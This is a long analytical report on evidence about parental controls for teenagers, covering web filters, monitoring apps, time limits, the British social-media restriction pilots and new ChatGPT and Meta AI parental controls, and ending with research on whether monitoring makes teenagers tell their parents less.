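But a web filter could not have prevented most of the seven experiences, including impersonation, a stolen password, being cheated out of money and contact from strangers. Only 2% of the adolescents, about ten, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, far too few to test whether filters reduce such experiences. The study therefore shows that a broadband filter does not protect teenagers from online trouble in general, but it provides little evidence on how well filters do their main job, blocking sexual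 content.

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash tested whether filters keep teenagers from seeing sexual material online. They used a 2010 survey of 13,176 young people aged 11 to 16 in 25 European countries and ran their own survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. In both surveys, parents reported whether they used filters, and the teenagers reported in private what they had seen.

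To judge whether a difference mattered, the researchers adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. Their version is the number of households that must use filters for one more teenager to avoid sexual material. In the European survey, 23.2% of teenagers without filters and 16.5% of those with filters had seen a sexual image or video in the past year. The difference is 6.7 in 100, so about 15 households would have to use filters to spare one teenager.

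| Images or video of | Europe 2010, no filter | Europe 2010, filter | Households per teenager spared | Britain 2018, no filter | Britain 2018, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17% | 12% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| Someone's private parts | 12% | 8% | 26 | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 4% | 2% | 77 | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 | 39% | 39% |

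The British figures cover six months instead of a year. They do not include household numbers because only the difference for violent material was statistically significant.

Even the modest European estimate of the benefit is probably too high, because the comparison did not account for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds were less likely to have seen anything sexual (8% against 35%). Teenagers in filtered homes therefore tended to be younger and would have seen less even if the filters did nothing. Assuming equal numbers of young people at every age, the published figures for each age suggest that this accounts for about 3 of the 6.7 percentage points. On that rough estimate, 28 households would have to use a filter to prevent one teenager from seeing sexual content.

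The British result is weaker evidence against filters than it looks. Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis before collecting the data, so the finding is hard to dismiss as lucky or selective. They called it conclusive evidence that filters were not effective, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* put the same conclusion in its title. But with a sample this size, the margin of error on the difference for any sexual material is about six percentage points either way. The survey rules out the benefit Przybylski and Nash had set as worthwhile, which was one teenager spared for fewer than ten households using filters, but it leaves open a smaller benefit of one for every 28.

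In homes with filters, 14% of teenagers had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without them. Filters are very unlikely to have caused the difference. This may be another case of reverse causation, since some parents may have switched on a filter after discovering what their child was watching.

Both surveys also asked teenagers whether they had seen the material at all, wherever they were and whether or not they had looked for it. Filters can easily fail to change the answer. A boy whose filter blocked a hundred pages at home still counts as exposed if a friend showed him one video on the bus. Ybarra and colleagues, by contrast, asked about unwanted exposure, which filters may prevent more effectively than deliberate viewing.

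Whether 15 or 28 households is too many depends on the expense and drawbacks of filtering. Przybylski and Nash took their threshold of ten from medicine, where treatments can be expensive and have side effects. Many parents can switch on a filter for free in a few minutes. The main drawback is that teenagers lose access to harmless information.

### What filters block by mistake

In Tutor's survey, 61% of parents said a filter got in the way of harmless searches at least sometimes. 65% said it blocked too much information about drugs and alcohol, 56% about medical treatment and 53% about healthy relationships. Przybylski and Nash point out that such overblocking hurts teenagers most when they have nobody to ask offline, and they mention gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers in particular. Teenagers often ask chatbots about health and relationships too, so a strict chatbot filter could do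 the same harm.

The filters also let some pornography through. Seventeen percent of the parents said their child had come across it by accident while the filter was on, and 15% said their child had found it on purpose. Still, 93% were very or somewhat confident that their filter blocked what they didn't want their children to see. Parents can report only what they know about, so the real failure rates may well be higher.

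These figures call for some caution. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, commissioned the survey. Tutor uses it to argue that filters are not enough, and has elsewhere argued for age checks on pornography sites. Nobody tested the filters or questioned the children, who were aged 4 to 18. The survey also left out parents without filters, so it cannot show how much more the children of those parents saw.

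### Do monitoring apps lead to more risk?

Critics of monitoring apps often cite *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 215 American parents and their teenagers aged 13 to 17. Parents reported how often they used software to check their teenager's messages or apps, and 54% did so at least rarely. Parents and teenagers both reported how often in the past year the teenager had experienced leaks of personal information, sexual solicitation, harassment and explicit content.

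Teenagers who reported more problems were more likely to have parents who used the software. The odds that parents used it doubled with each extra point on a five-point scale of how often these problems happened. If one teenager's parents had a 50% chance of using it, the parents of an otherwise similar teenager who scored one point higher would have a 67% chance. A full point is a large difference, since the typical teenager scored 1.25, close to the bottom of the scale.

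The researchers set out to explain which parents use the apps, not how the apps affect teenagers. But in a 2018 press release from their university, *Apps to keep children safe online may be counterproductive*, Wisniewski, one of the researchers, said that most such apps "ultimately do little to keep them safe online". The survey alone can't support that claim, because its figures could have several explanations.

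Parents may install an app after something has gone wrong, which the researchers considered more likely than the app causing the trouble. But one of their own results counts against this explanation. If parents were reacting to incidents, those who knew of more incidents should have used the apps more. Yet when the researchers used parents' reports of trouble instead of teenagers', the link between trouble and app use disappeared, and the margin of error allows only a slight one. Parents might still react to something vaguer, such as a daughter who has become withdrawn or has fallen out with her friends.

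Another possibility is that some parents are more likely both to install the apps and to have a teenager who runs into trouble. Parents who gave their teenagers little say were the most likely to use the apps, and their teenagers had more problems with other young people and more trouble online. The odds were still doubled after adjusting for this parenting style and for how much the teenager used the internet. But a questionnaire can only measure these so well, and it can't capture every other difference between families that read a 16-year-old's messages and families that don't.

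The apps could also do harm. A teenager who resents the monitoring may take more risks on a device the parents don't know about, or stop asking them for advice. This survey offers no direct evidence of either. It also doesn't suggest that close parenting is the problem. In a follow-up analysis, teenagers whose parents supervised them more strictly in general had less trouble online, and those with more involved parents had fewer problems among their peers.

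Reverse causation, family differences and harm from monitoring could each explain part of the link, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate them. The survey also groups parents who rarely check which apps are installed with parents who read every message. The safest reading is that it found no sign of protection, though the apps could still protect monitored teenagers who would otherwise have had even more trouble. To find out, researchers would have to follow families from before they install an app, or assign the apps at random. Przybylski and Nash asked for randomised trials of filters for the same reason.

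In two recent studies, Alkhalifah and Bukar surveyed 388 and 541 parents in Saudi Arabia to find out what makes parents want to use parental control apps. A parent's wish to use an app is poor evidence that it works, as the confident parents in Tutor's survey show.

Monitoring apps create their own privacy risk because they collect a child's messages, location and browsing in one place. *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight* (Akter, Godfrey and colleagues, 2022) reports a finding by Feal and colleagues (2020) that 72% of parental control apps shared data with companies their privacy policies did not mention. *Assessing parent privacy awareness and coping appraisals* (Alkhalifah and Bukar, 2026) describes large security breaches that exposed monitored children's records, and apps that can secretly take screenshots or listen to calls.

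### Time limits and compulsive use

According to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*, a study Meta carried out with the University of Chicago found that parental supervision, including time limits and restricted access, had minimal impact on teenagers' compulsive social media use. The study, known as Project MYST, came up in testimony in early 2026 at a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman identified as K.G.M. was suing social media companies over products she called addictive and dangerous. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) gives the same account and adds that teenagers who had been through stressful events found it harder to regulate their use.

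The finding fits the near-zero correlations between restriction and problematic internet use in the meta-analysis by Lukavská and colleagues. It matters partly because Meta offers parents time limits as a safety measure. But the evidence here is press accounts of testimony about an internal study, which is weak support for a causal word like "impact". Unless Meta assigned the limits to families at random, reverse causation could be hiding a small benefit here too. The March 2026 decision, which Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026) calls a landmark, concerned the companies' responsibility, so it does not prove that parental controls fail.

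A time limit can also work as intended without reducing a teenager's compulsion to use an app. A phone that locks at 11 p.m. may give a 14-year-old another hour of sleep even if she thinks about Instagram as much as before. Parental control apps can also be distracting themselves. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, cites a 2023 study by Radesky and colleagues in which these apps sent the most notifications during school hours.

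### Apps that parents and teenagers manage together

Some researchers want to replace one-sided control with tools that parents and teenagers run together. Park, Akter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* that restriction trades teenagers' privacy for safety, and that software should help teenagers handle risks themselves. Wisniewski is a co-author of that paper, the app audit, the 2018 survey and both prototypes below. Much of the case against conventional apps and for these alternatives comes from one group of collaborators, and it would be stronger if others had tested it.

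For *Circle of Trust* (2020), Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski built an Android app that lets parents monitor a child's text messages but doesn't block anything. Parent and child negotiate which contacts to trust. Every contact starts out untrusted, and the child has to ask the parent to change that. The parent can read every message exchanged with an untrusted contact, but for a trusted one sees only a summary and any messages the software flags, for instance for swearing or explicit pictures.

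Seventeen pairs of parents and children aged 9 to 17 compared Circle of Trust with a conventional parental control app. On average, both parents and children found Circle of Trust more useful and easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it. They also expected it to improve trust and communication. Participants who cared most about control and about seeing everything preferred the conventional app. The researchers concluded that Circle of Trust suited teenagers better than younger children.

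CO-oPS, the app that Akter and colleagues tested, treats parents and teenagers more equally. Each can see which apps the other has installed and what data those apps have permission to use, such as contacts or location. Either can hide an app from the other. The researchers had 19 pairs of parents and teenagers (aged 13 to 17) try CO-oPS during a video call and then remove it.

Parents and teenagers liked being able to see each other's apps and thought it would start conversations, but they disliked the option to hide apps. Although the app gave both the same controls, parents were keener on mutual oversight than teenagers, who felt it was not their place to check on their parents and preferred to use the app to look after their own phones. Parents were also more willing to take their teenager's advice than teenagers were to take theirs.

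Neither study measured safety. Participants judged the apps in research sessions with the people who had designed them, and a family that likes an app on a video call may no longer use it a month later. The evidence is slightly better for FamiLync, a prototype by Ko and colleagues that lets parents and teenagers limit their phone use together. Wisniewski and colleagues report that it significantly reduced smartphone use and improved family relationships, though using a phone less does not necessarily make teenagers safer on it. Young adults looking back on their teens seem to want something similar. In *Beyond Parental Control*, 39 American undergraduates redesigned parental control apps, keeping the emphasis on safety but adding more privacy, more independence and better ways for parents and teenagers to talk.

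The new chatbot controls include parts of this approach, such as the topic list that Meta shows to both parent and teenager, but not the negotiation. Circle of Trust let a parent and teenager agree on which contacts were private, but Meta AI gives them no way to agree that school gossip is private and questions about drugs are not.

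## How many teenagers do the controls reach, and how do they get around them?

Meta and OpenAI have announced many parental controls but published few figures on who uses them, so it is hard to say what share of teenagers have a parent connected to their chatbot account. Teenagers with a connected parent can get around the controls in at least four ways, and the parent is told about only one of them. Detailed evidence on how families cope with such limits comes from a 2026 British study that restricted social media, not chatbots. About six in ten families said they kept to the restriction completely, but many teenagers turned to other devices and apps.

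### Uptake

In April 2026, Meta said that the number of American teenagers enrolled in its supervision tools had more than doubled since the previous year. It gave neither the number nor the share of teenagers enrolled, so it is unclear whether the tools reach few teenagers or many. Enrolment also shows only that a parent's account is connected to a teenager's. A parent who enrolled in 2025 to see whom their teenager was messaging may never have opened the list of AI topics, which Meta added later.

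Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teenage use, which found that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Neither the article nor OpenAI's August announcement of ChatGPT for Teens gives a figure for linked accounts. Even a very large number of linked families could be a small share, because ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*.

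Surveys of older tools give only a wide range for how many parents might use the controls. In the European survey that Przybylski and Nash analysed, 15% of parents of 16-year-olds used a filter, while in the survey by Ghosh and colleagues, 54% of parents used monitoring software at least rarely. Unlike a broadband filter, linking a ChatGPT account also requires the teenager to accept the parent's invitation, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains. Some teenagers will refuse, and some parents will not ask because they expect an argument. OpenAI told reporters that even after both agree, it may take hours for the accounts to link and the alerts to become active.

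TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes parental controls as a separate layer from ChatGPT's automatic safeguards, so teenagers without a linked parent still get the automatic ones if OpenAI recognises them as under 18. But no parent can set quiet hours for them or receive alerts.

### The British pilots

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the research firm Savanta to study how families manage when a teenager's social media is restricted. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Savanta interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with a parent, that spring. From 2 to 31 May, families either lived with one of three restrictions or carried on as before in a control group of 78. Savanta interviewed 307 of the 309 families again in June.

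The restrictions applied to Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit. WhatsApp, iMessage and YouTube stayed available. Parents set up the limits themselves, using the controls built into the phone:

- a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app;
- a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m.;
- removal of all six apps, with reinstallation blocked.

Recruiters explained all four options and put each family in the group it felt most comfortable with, so Savanta's groups were not randomly assigned. Some families could not manage their restriction and followed another group's rules instead.

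| Restriction | Families | Kept to it completely | Mostly kept to it, with small changes | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day per app | 75 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Curfew, 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 81 | 65% | 28% | 6% |
| Apps removed | 73 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| All three | 229 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Families kept best to the harshest restriction, removing the apps, partly because a parent who deletes an app and blocks its return has fewer decisions to make afterwards. Selection probably matters too. Some families who were due to remove the apps decided beforehand that they couldn't enforce this and chose a milder restriction. Most of those who stayed were already using parental controls or keeping phones out of bedrooms, so a typical family would probably do worse than 70%.

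The figures may also reflect teenagers' phone use better than their overall use. Savanta did not monitor anyone's devices, and it found a lot of switching to laptops, browsers and old phones in the group with the best compliance.

#### The 15-minute limit

Teenagers bargained most over the daily limit, because it could cut them off mid-conversation at any time of day. They moved their chats to WhatsApp or iMessage, borrowed other people's phones, or opened the apps on a laptop. Many who tried to get around the limit did so less often as the month went on, either because they had got used to it or because they could reach their friends in other ways.

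Parents made many exceptions to the limit. They raised it, exempted particular apps or relaxed it for revision, and some forgot to restore it afterwards. Others made it stricter than they intended, allowing 15 minutes for all the apps together.

Teenagers in this group often said they had become more deliberate, saving their minutes for messages instead of scrolling. Many reported better concentration and more time with their family. Sleep improved less consistently because some replaced late-night TikTok with television or games. Most families wanted to keep a limit but commonly suggested setting it between 30 minutes and two hours.

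Meta also lets parents cap a teenager's time at 15 minutes a day, including time with its chatbot. The British families' experience suggests that few would keep to such a low cap for long, though a conversation with Meta AI is easier to end than one with a friend.

#### The curfew

Families found the curfew the easiest restriction to run because the phone enforced it automatically and many households already had a similar rule about phones at bedtime. Teenagers most often adapted by changing when they used their phones. They messaged intensively before nine at night and caught up after seven in the morning, so their daytime use hardly changed or even rose. Some switched to a tablet or spare phone, and others talked to friends through a games console.

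Parents allowed exceptions for sleepovers, travel and special events, and some set a later cut-off at weekends. A few had accidentally locked the whole phone, including the alarm clock or homework tools.

This group reported the most consistent improvement in sleep. Teenagers described going to bed earlier, falling asleep faster and feeling less tired the next day. They were also the most likely to keep the restriction voluntarily, usually with a slightly later cut-off. ChatGPT's quiet hours work in much the same way, except that they apply to the account, so they still hold if the teenager switches to a tablet and uses the same login.

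#### Removing the apps

Removing the apps reduced social media use the most and did the most damage to teenagers' social lives. Many had their friends' contact details only in Snapchat. The first week was often miserable, with arguments, boredom and a fear of being left out. Getting the apps back on the phone was difficult, so these teenagers used more elaborate workarounds than those in the other groups. Some parents responded by confiscating spare devices or moving the laptop into the living room, which led teenagers to try again to get around the restrictions.

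Families usually made exceptions for practical reasons. One parent never completely blocked Snapchat because their daughter used it to arrange her walk to school. Other families restored apps that a teenager seemed to need for studying or keeping in touch. Families who completed the month often reported better concentration, more time together and a sense of calm, but few wanted to keep a complete ban.

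In all three groups, teenagers most often replaced time on social media with television, YouTube, games or messaging, so their total screen time did not necessarily fall. Some also read, drew or played sport more, especially those who already had a club or hobby.

### Why the pilots cannot show cause

Families chose their own restriction, so the groups differed before the month began. For example, a family that already collects phones at bedtime might choose the curfew, while a family with no rules joins the control group. If the first teenager sleeps better in June, the old bedtime rule or a more orderly household may explain it. Savanta found that many curfew families already had such a rule, and that a lot of them noticed little change. Switching between groups also made the comparison less reliable.

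Savanta also relied on what teenagers and parents reported, and nobody measured sleep or screen time independently. Participants knew which restriction they were testing, so an enthusiastic parent may have noticed improvements that a sceptical one would have missed. Savanta says it designed the study to explore experiences rather than estimate effects.

May was an unusual month because it is revision season for British school exams, which gave some teenagers a reason to put the phone away and others a reason to use it. It also included a week's holiday, when boredom made the limits harder to bear. The control group had the same exams and holiday, but it can't show how much these affected families who differed from it in other ways.

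Some features of the trial made compliance easier than it would be when a parent sets quiet hours on ChatGPT at home. Families knew that the restriction would end after a month, and they received up to £100 for taking part. Parents could also blame the researchers for the rule. "He was more compliant because he knew it was a research process", one parent explained.

Savanta warns that the social drawbacks may have been unusually large because the teenagers' friends had no restrictions. That is a good reason not to use the pilots to predict the effects of a national ban, but it matters less for parental controls, which normally apply to one teenager whose friends have different rules or none. For evidence of cause and effect, Savanta points to a forthcoming randomised trial by Born in Bradford, a research programme in the north of England. The trial, based in schools, will restrict social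 media for whole classes at once.

### Ways around the chatbot controls

Teenagers have less reason to evade limits on chatbots than on social media, but they can do it more easily. In the pilots, the strongest motive for breaking the rules was to reach friends, who were on Snapchat and often nowhere else. Teenagers don't need ChatGPT to reach their friends, so they lose little by switching to another chatbot, which can answer the same question about homework or a bad mood straight away.

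The ways around the controls fall into four categories.

| Route | Is the parent told? | What protection is left |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinking the accounts | Yes, on ChatGPT | The automatic teenage safeguards, if OpenAI recognises the user as under 18 |
| Using an unlinked account, or one registered to an adult | No | The same safeguards, but an adult account gets them only if age prediction catches it |
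| Using another device | No | ChatGPT's settings still apply on the same account; limits set on the phone do not |
| Using another chatbot | No | Whatever that chatbot provides |

Parents are most likely to notice unlinking because OpenAI notifies them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* confirms. They can then ask what happened. The other workarounds leave the accounts linked, so parents have no reason to suspect anything has changed. A teenager who wants to avoid an argument therefore has an incentive to stay linked and ask awkward questions elsewhere.

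Meta's topic summaries have a similar gap even within the company's own products. A parent using supervision on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger sees only the topics the teenager asked Meta AI about in that app. If the teenager uses Meta AI on both Instagram and Messenger, the parent has to check both.

Parents also cause some of the gaps. In the pilots, parents less confident with technology often relied on their child to configure the restriction, or switched off the Wi-Fi instead. Some set the wrong limits, and others forgot to turn them back on. Parents who need their 15-year-old's help to link the accounts may also need it to understand what the settings do.

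#### How often do teenagers use these routes?

None of the uptake figures above measures how often teenagers get around chatbot controls. The British pilots come closest, but they counted families who broke the rules, not individual workarounds, and the rules covered social media. OpenAI could use its own records to count how many accounts have been unlinked. Second accounts are harder to detect. Researchers would have to ask teenagers about them in private, and some would not admit to having one.

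Many teenagers have already used more than one chatbot, so they could turn to another if a parent restricted one. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is the default AI for US teens* reports that in the Pew Research Center's autumn 2025 survey, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT, 23% had used Gemini, and 64% had used any chatbot. If nobody had used both ChatGPT and Gemini, the total would be at least 82%, so at least 18% of teenagers, or about three in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users, must have used both.

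Many of the teenagers who have used two chatbots could move to another without any new skill, and perhaps without a new account. Using two isn't evidence of evading restrictions, since most of these teenagers were probably curious or already had Gemini on their phones.

These figures don't show whether teenagers move to something less safe. The British teenagers mostly moved to television, games and messaging, which are not obviously more dangerous than TikTok. Changing chatbots could be worse. A 15-year-old who moves from a linked ChatGPT account to Gemini may find similar filters there, but Google's guide for parents describes no safety alerts for his age. If quiet hours on ChatGPT drove him to a small companion app with no filters, they would have made him less safe. To find out how common this is, researchers would need records or diaries of all the chatbots teenagers use before and after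 their parents turn on the controls.

### How much chatbot use do the controls cover?

Coverage is the share of all teenagers' chatbot use that takes place under a parent's controls. It equals the share of teenagers who are linked, multiplied by the share of linked teenagers who stay linked, multiplied by the share of their chatbot use that happens on the linked account. Because these shares are multiplied, small gaps in each add up quickly.

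The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Imagine 1,000 teenagers who each have one chatbot conversation a day:

- 30% link their account to a parent's, which leaves 300 teenagers;
- 80% of them stay linked, which leaves 240;
- 70% of their conversations take place on the linked account, which leaves 168.

The controls therefore cover 168 of 1,000 conversations (about 17%), even though most linked teenagers stay linked and mostly use the linked account. An alert system could not detect a crisis in the other 83% of conversations, even if it caught every crisis in the ones it covered.

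The smallest share, that of teenagers who link an account, limits coverage the most. With the other shares unchanged, coverage would rise from 17% to 21% if nobody unlinked, to 24% if linked teenagers used no other account or chatbot, and to 56% if every teenager linked an account. With numbers like these, a company that wanted to protect more teenagers would do better to persuade more families to link than to make unlinking harder.

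Coverage may be lower than average for sensitive conversations, because teenagers who use several accounts are unlikely to divide their conversations at random. A girl may do her homework on the linked account and ask about self-harm on another one. If only 30% of the linked teenagers' sensitive conversations took place on the linked account, the controls would cover about 7% of all such conversations (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072). But worried parents may be more likely to link accounts, which would make coverage better among the teenagers who most need it.

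The calculation describes a whole population, so it is a poor guide to any one family. The controls cover all of a teenager's chatbot use if the teenager stays linked to a parent and uses nothing else, but they may miss everything that matters if the teenager has a second account.

### Can a leaky limit still help?

A limit that a teenager can get around may still reduce harm by making the risky behaviour less convenient. For example, a 14-year-old who can't open an app in bed may go to sleep, even though there is a laptop downstairs. Such a limit can help even if it stops only tired or bored teenagers, who may be far more common than determined ones.

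The British pilots offer some support for the idea that inconvenience helps. Teenagers could easily evade the curfew with a spare device, and many simply used social media earlier in the evening, yet the curfew group reported the most consistent improvement in sleep. One 16-year-old no longer lost an hour by watching a few more videos. Teenagers in the control group described the same late scrolling and tiredness but rarely changed their habits without a rule. Families chose their group, which could account for part of the difference.

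OpenAI's figures on break reminders are weaker evidence. Teenagers can ignore the reminders, but in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared, they took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations would have ended that soon anyway, especially among teenagers who average less than 15 minutes a day. OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random group of users to find out how many stop because of it.

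Inconvenience probably matters less for chatbots than it did in the pilots. Quiet hours on ChatGPT block only ChatGPT, and another chatbot may be on the same screen. Limiting the whole phone at night is a bigger obstacle, but it may also block the alarm, a revision app or a late message from a friend who needs help.

A small obstacle can also prevent helpful use. One 17-year-old in the curfew group, who struggled with mental health, had used the phone at night to escape distressing thoughts and said losing it was completely unfair. Quiet hours might take away a similar outlet from a teenager who talks to ChatGPT when unable to sleep. Parents would need to know what their teenager uses ChatGPT for before deciding when to switch it off.

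## Do rules and monitoring make teenagers tell their parents less?

Ordinary rules and questions seem to make little difference to how much teenagers tell their parents. Teenagers who feel spied on or manipulated keep more secrets, although studies disagree about whether the feeling or the secrecy comes first. The way parents present a rule may matter too. In a British experiment, teenagers expected that they would hide less from a mother who explained a restriction and tried to understand their view than from one who used threats or guilt. None of this research involved chatbots. Most of it is about teenagers' free time, and the rest is about phones and the internet.

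### Where parents get their information

Researchers once assumed that parents who monitor their teenagers know more about them and can therefore keep them out of trouble. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that this idea rested on a poor measure of monitoring. Most researchers asked how much parents knew about where their teenagers went and what they did, but not how parents found out, and treated the best-informed parents as the closest monitors. A father whose daughter tells him everything would count as a close monitor even if he never asked her a question.

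In 2000, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr measured what parents did separately from what they knew. They asked 14-year-olds in Sweden about three ways parents might learn about their lives: asking questions (which researchers call solicitation), making rules, such as requiring permission to stay out late, and relying on what the teenager chose to tell them. Parents' knowledge was more strongly and consistently linked to what teenagers told them than to questions or rules. Teenagers who told their parents more also reported less delinquency, such as theft and vandalism.

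Stattin and Kerr described this as voluntary disclosure, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of the survey questions asked whether teenagers were willing to tell their parents things. A boy who answers his mother truthfully whenever she asks, but otherwise says nothing, could score as highly as one who volunteers everything. Researchers would then attribute his mother's knowledge to his openness, when she got it by asking. A single survey also can't show whether openness keeps teenagers out of trouble or trouble makes them less open.

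Kerr, Stattin and Burk addressed the second problem in 2010 by following Swedish teenagers over time. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted that teenagers would tell them more later, according to *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). Teenagers who told their parents more went on to commit fewer offences, and those who committed more offences went on to tell their parents less, as *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog, 2019) reports.

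Selçuk and colleagues then tested this in eight countries: Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They surveyed 1,215 adolescents at ages 13, 15 and 16. Besides parents' questions and rules, they measured psychological control, which means manipulating a child through guilt or withdrawal of affection. Rules and questions again did not predict how much adolescents later told their parents. Psychological control did so indirectly. Adolescents who reported more of it later felt more overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled later told their parents less.

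The result for parents' questions depended on how telling was measured. When the researchers left out the survey items about keeping secrets and kept only those about volunteering information, teenagers whose parents asked more questions told them more later. A teenager may respond to a mother's interest by talking more about school and friends while keeping the same few secrets. But all the answers came from the adolescents, so anger at her parents might have led a teenager to rate them as more controlling and herself as less open.

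Earlier research gives little evidence that rules lead teenagers to tell their parents more. Rules did not predict greater disclosure in longitudinal studies from Canada and northern Europe. In a comparison of three countries, rules were associated with less disclosure in the Philippines and the United States but not in Chile. In *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, parental control was almost unrelated to how much children told their parents (a coefficient of 0.02), while attachment to parents was more clearly related (0.15). Children who drank alcohol told their parents less than those who didn't.

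Parents therefore have little reason to expect that setting quiet hours on ChatGPT will make their teenagers tell them less, at least if teenagers see quiet hours as an ordinary rule. They also have little reason to expect teenagers to tell them more.

### Feeling spied on

Prying has had worse results than rules. In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, Hawk and colleagues (2013) investigated whether parents who pry end up knowing less. They followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 on average at the start, and both their parents for three years. The adolescents reported how much they felt their parents invaded their privacy, and the parents reported how much they knew about their child.

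Adolescents who felt more invaded had mothers and fathers who knew less a year later. Growing secrecy helped to explain this link for mothers, but not for fathers. Adolescents who felt invaded hid more, and their mothers noticed the secrecy and then reported knowing less. Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* quotes Hawk as warning highly intrusive parents that "it is ultimately going to backfire on them".

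Hawk's team measured how adolescents felt rather than what their parents did, though Nautilus calls these parents snoops. A mother who reads her son's messages and never gets caught may not show up in such a survey, while one who asks about his homework every evening may. The study is therefore better evidence about monitoring that teenagers resent than about monitoring in general.

#### Which comes first?

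Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues, in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, repeated the test and came to doubt the usual interpretation. They surveyed 244 pupils at a Dutch secondary school, with an average age just under 14, three times, three months apart. Pupils rated statements about their parents, such as whether they were "always nosing into my business", and reported how much they hid about school and their free time. A standard analysis showed the same pattern that Hawk's team had found. Pupils who felt more invaded were more secretive three months later, with a small standardised effect of 0.11. More secretive pupils also later felt slightly more invaded (0.08).

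Geurts and colleagues studied household rules with a method that separates differences between families from changes within each family. The standard analysis mixes the two, which can point in opposite directions. Suppose two girls rate their parents' prying and their own secrecy from 1 to 10, in autumn and again in spring.

| | Prying, autumn | Secrecy, autumn | Prying, spring | Secrecy, spring |
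|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Noor | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Emma and Noor were each less secretive in the season when their own parents pried more. Comparing the two families shows the opposite pattern, because Noor's parents pry more than Emma's and Noor keeps more secrets. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the paradox in their data. Pupils who generally felt that their privacy was more invaded were also much more secretive (a correlation of 0.65). But when pupils were more secretive than usual, they felt less invaded three months later (effects of −0.39 and −0.27 over the two intervals). Feeling more invaded than usual did not predict more secrecy. The researchers suggest that secrecy helps adolescents win some privacy. A girl who stops mentioning her boyfriend may face fewer questions about him, but her parents also know less.

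The same method gave the opposite result in China. In *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023) surveyed 289 adolescents, also aged about 13 or 14, every six months for a year. When these adolescents felt that their parents were invading their privacy more than usual, they later told their parents less and kept more secrets. How much they disclosed or kept secret did not predict how invaded they later felt. The researchers had reason to expect a weaker reaction, since traditional Chinese ideas of family privacy give parents more authority.

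Two small studies can't settle the question. The time between surveys may explain part of the difference in their results, because secrecy might reduce conflict for a few months before parents become suspicious again. The Dutch study also lost a quarter of its participants after the first survey. In all three studies, teenagers who felt invaded also tended to be secretive. The Chinese result is more worrying for a parent deciding whether to start reading a teenager's messages, and the Dutch result offers no evidence that reading them would make the teenager more open.

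### How the same rule can provoke or persuade

Psychologists have two main ideas about why teenagers hide things from parents who control them. The first is reactance, the urge to resist a rule because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. For example, a 15-year-old who had almost lost interest in an app may want it again when her father bans it.

The second idea comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people have a basic need to feel that they choose their own actions. It predicts that teenagers will accept limits more readily if parents support their autonomy by giving reasons, acknowledging the teenager's view and leaving some choice. Parents can do this and still set strict rules. For example, a mother can ban her son's phone from his bedroom while explaining that she is worried about his sleep, admitting that the rule is annoying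 and letting him decide where the phone charges.

#### An experiment with an imaginary mother

It is hard to tell from surveys whether a parent's manner affects how much a teenager hides, because a teenager who lies a lot may receive more threats. Weinstein and Przybylski (2019) avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *The Impacts of Motivational Framing of Technology Restrictions on Adolescent Concealment*. They also registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

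The participants were 1,000 adolescents aged 14 and 15 in England, Scotland and Wales, recruited through an online panel, who all lived with their mothers most or all of the time. They first described their own mothers, then read a short story about a 15-year-old (Robby for boys, Tracy for girls) whose mother restricts the use of a new smartphone app, AppMe, because she worries about its safety.

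The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. In one, the mother threatened punishment. In another, she used guilt and suggested her approval depended on obedience. In the autonomy-supportive version, she acknowledged the teenager's perspective, gave a reason and offered some choice. In the neutral version, she simply imposed the restriction.

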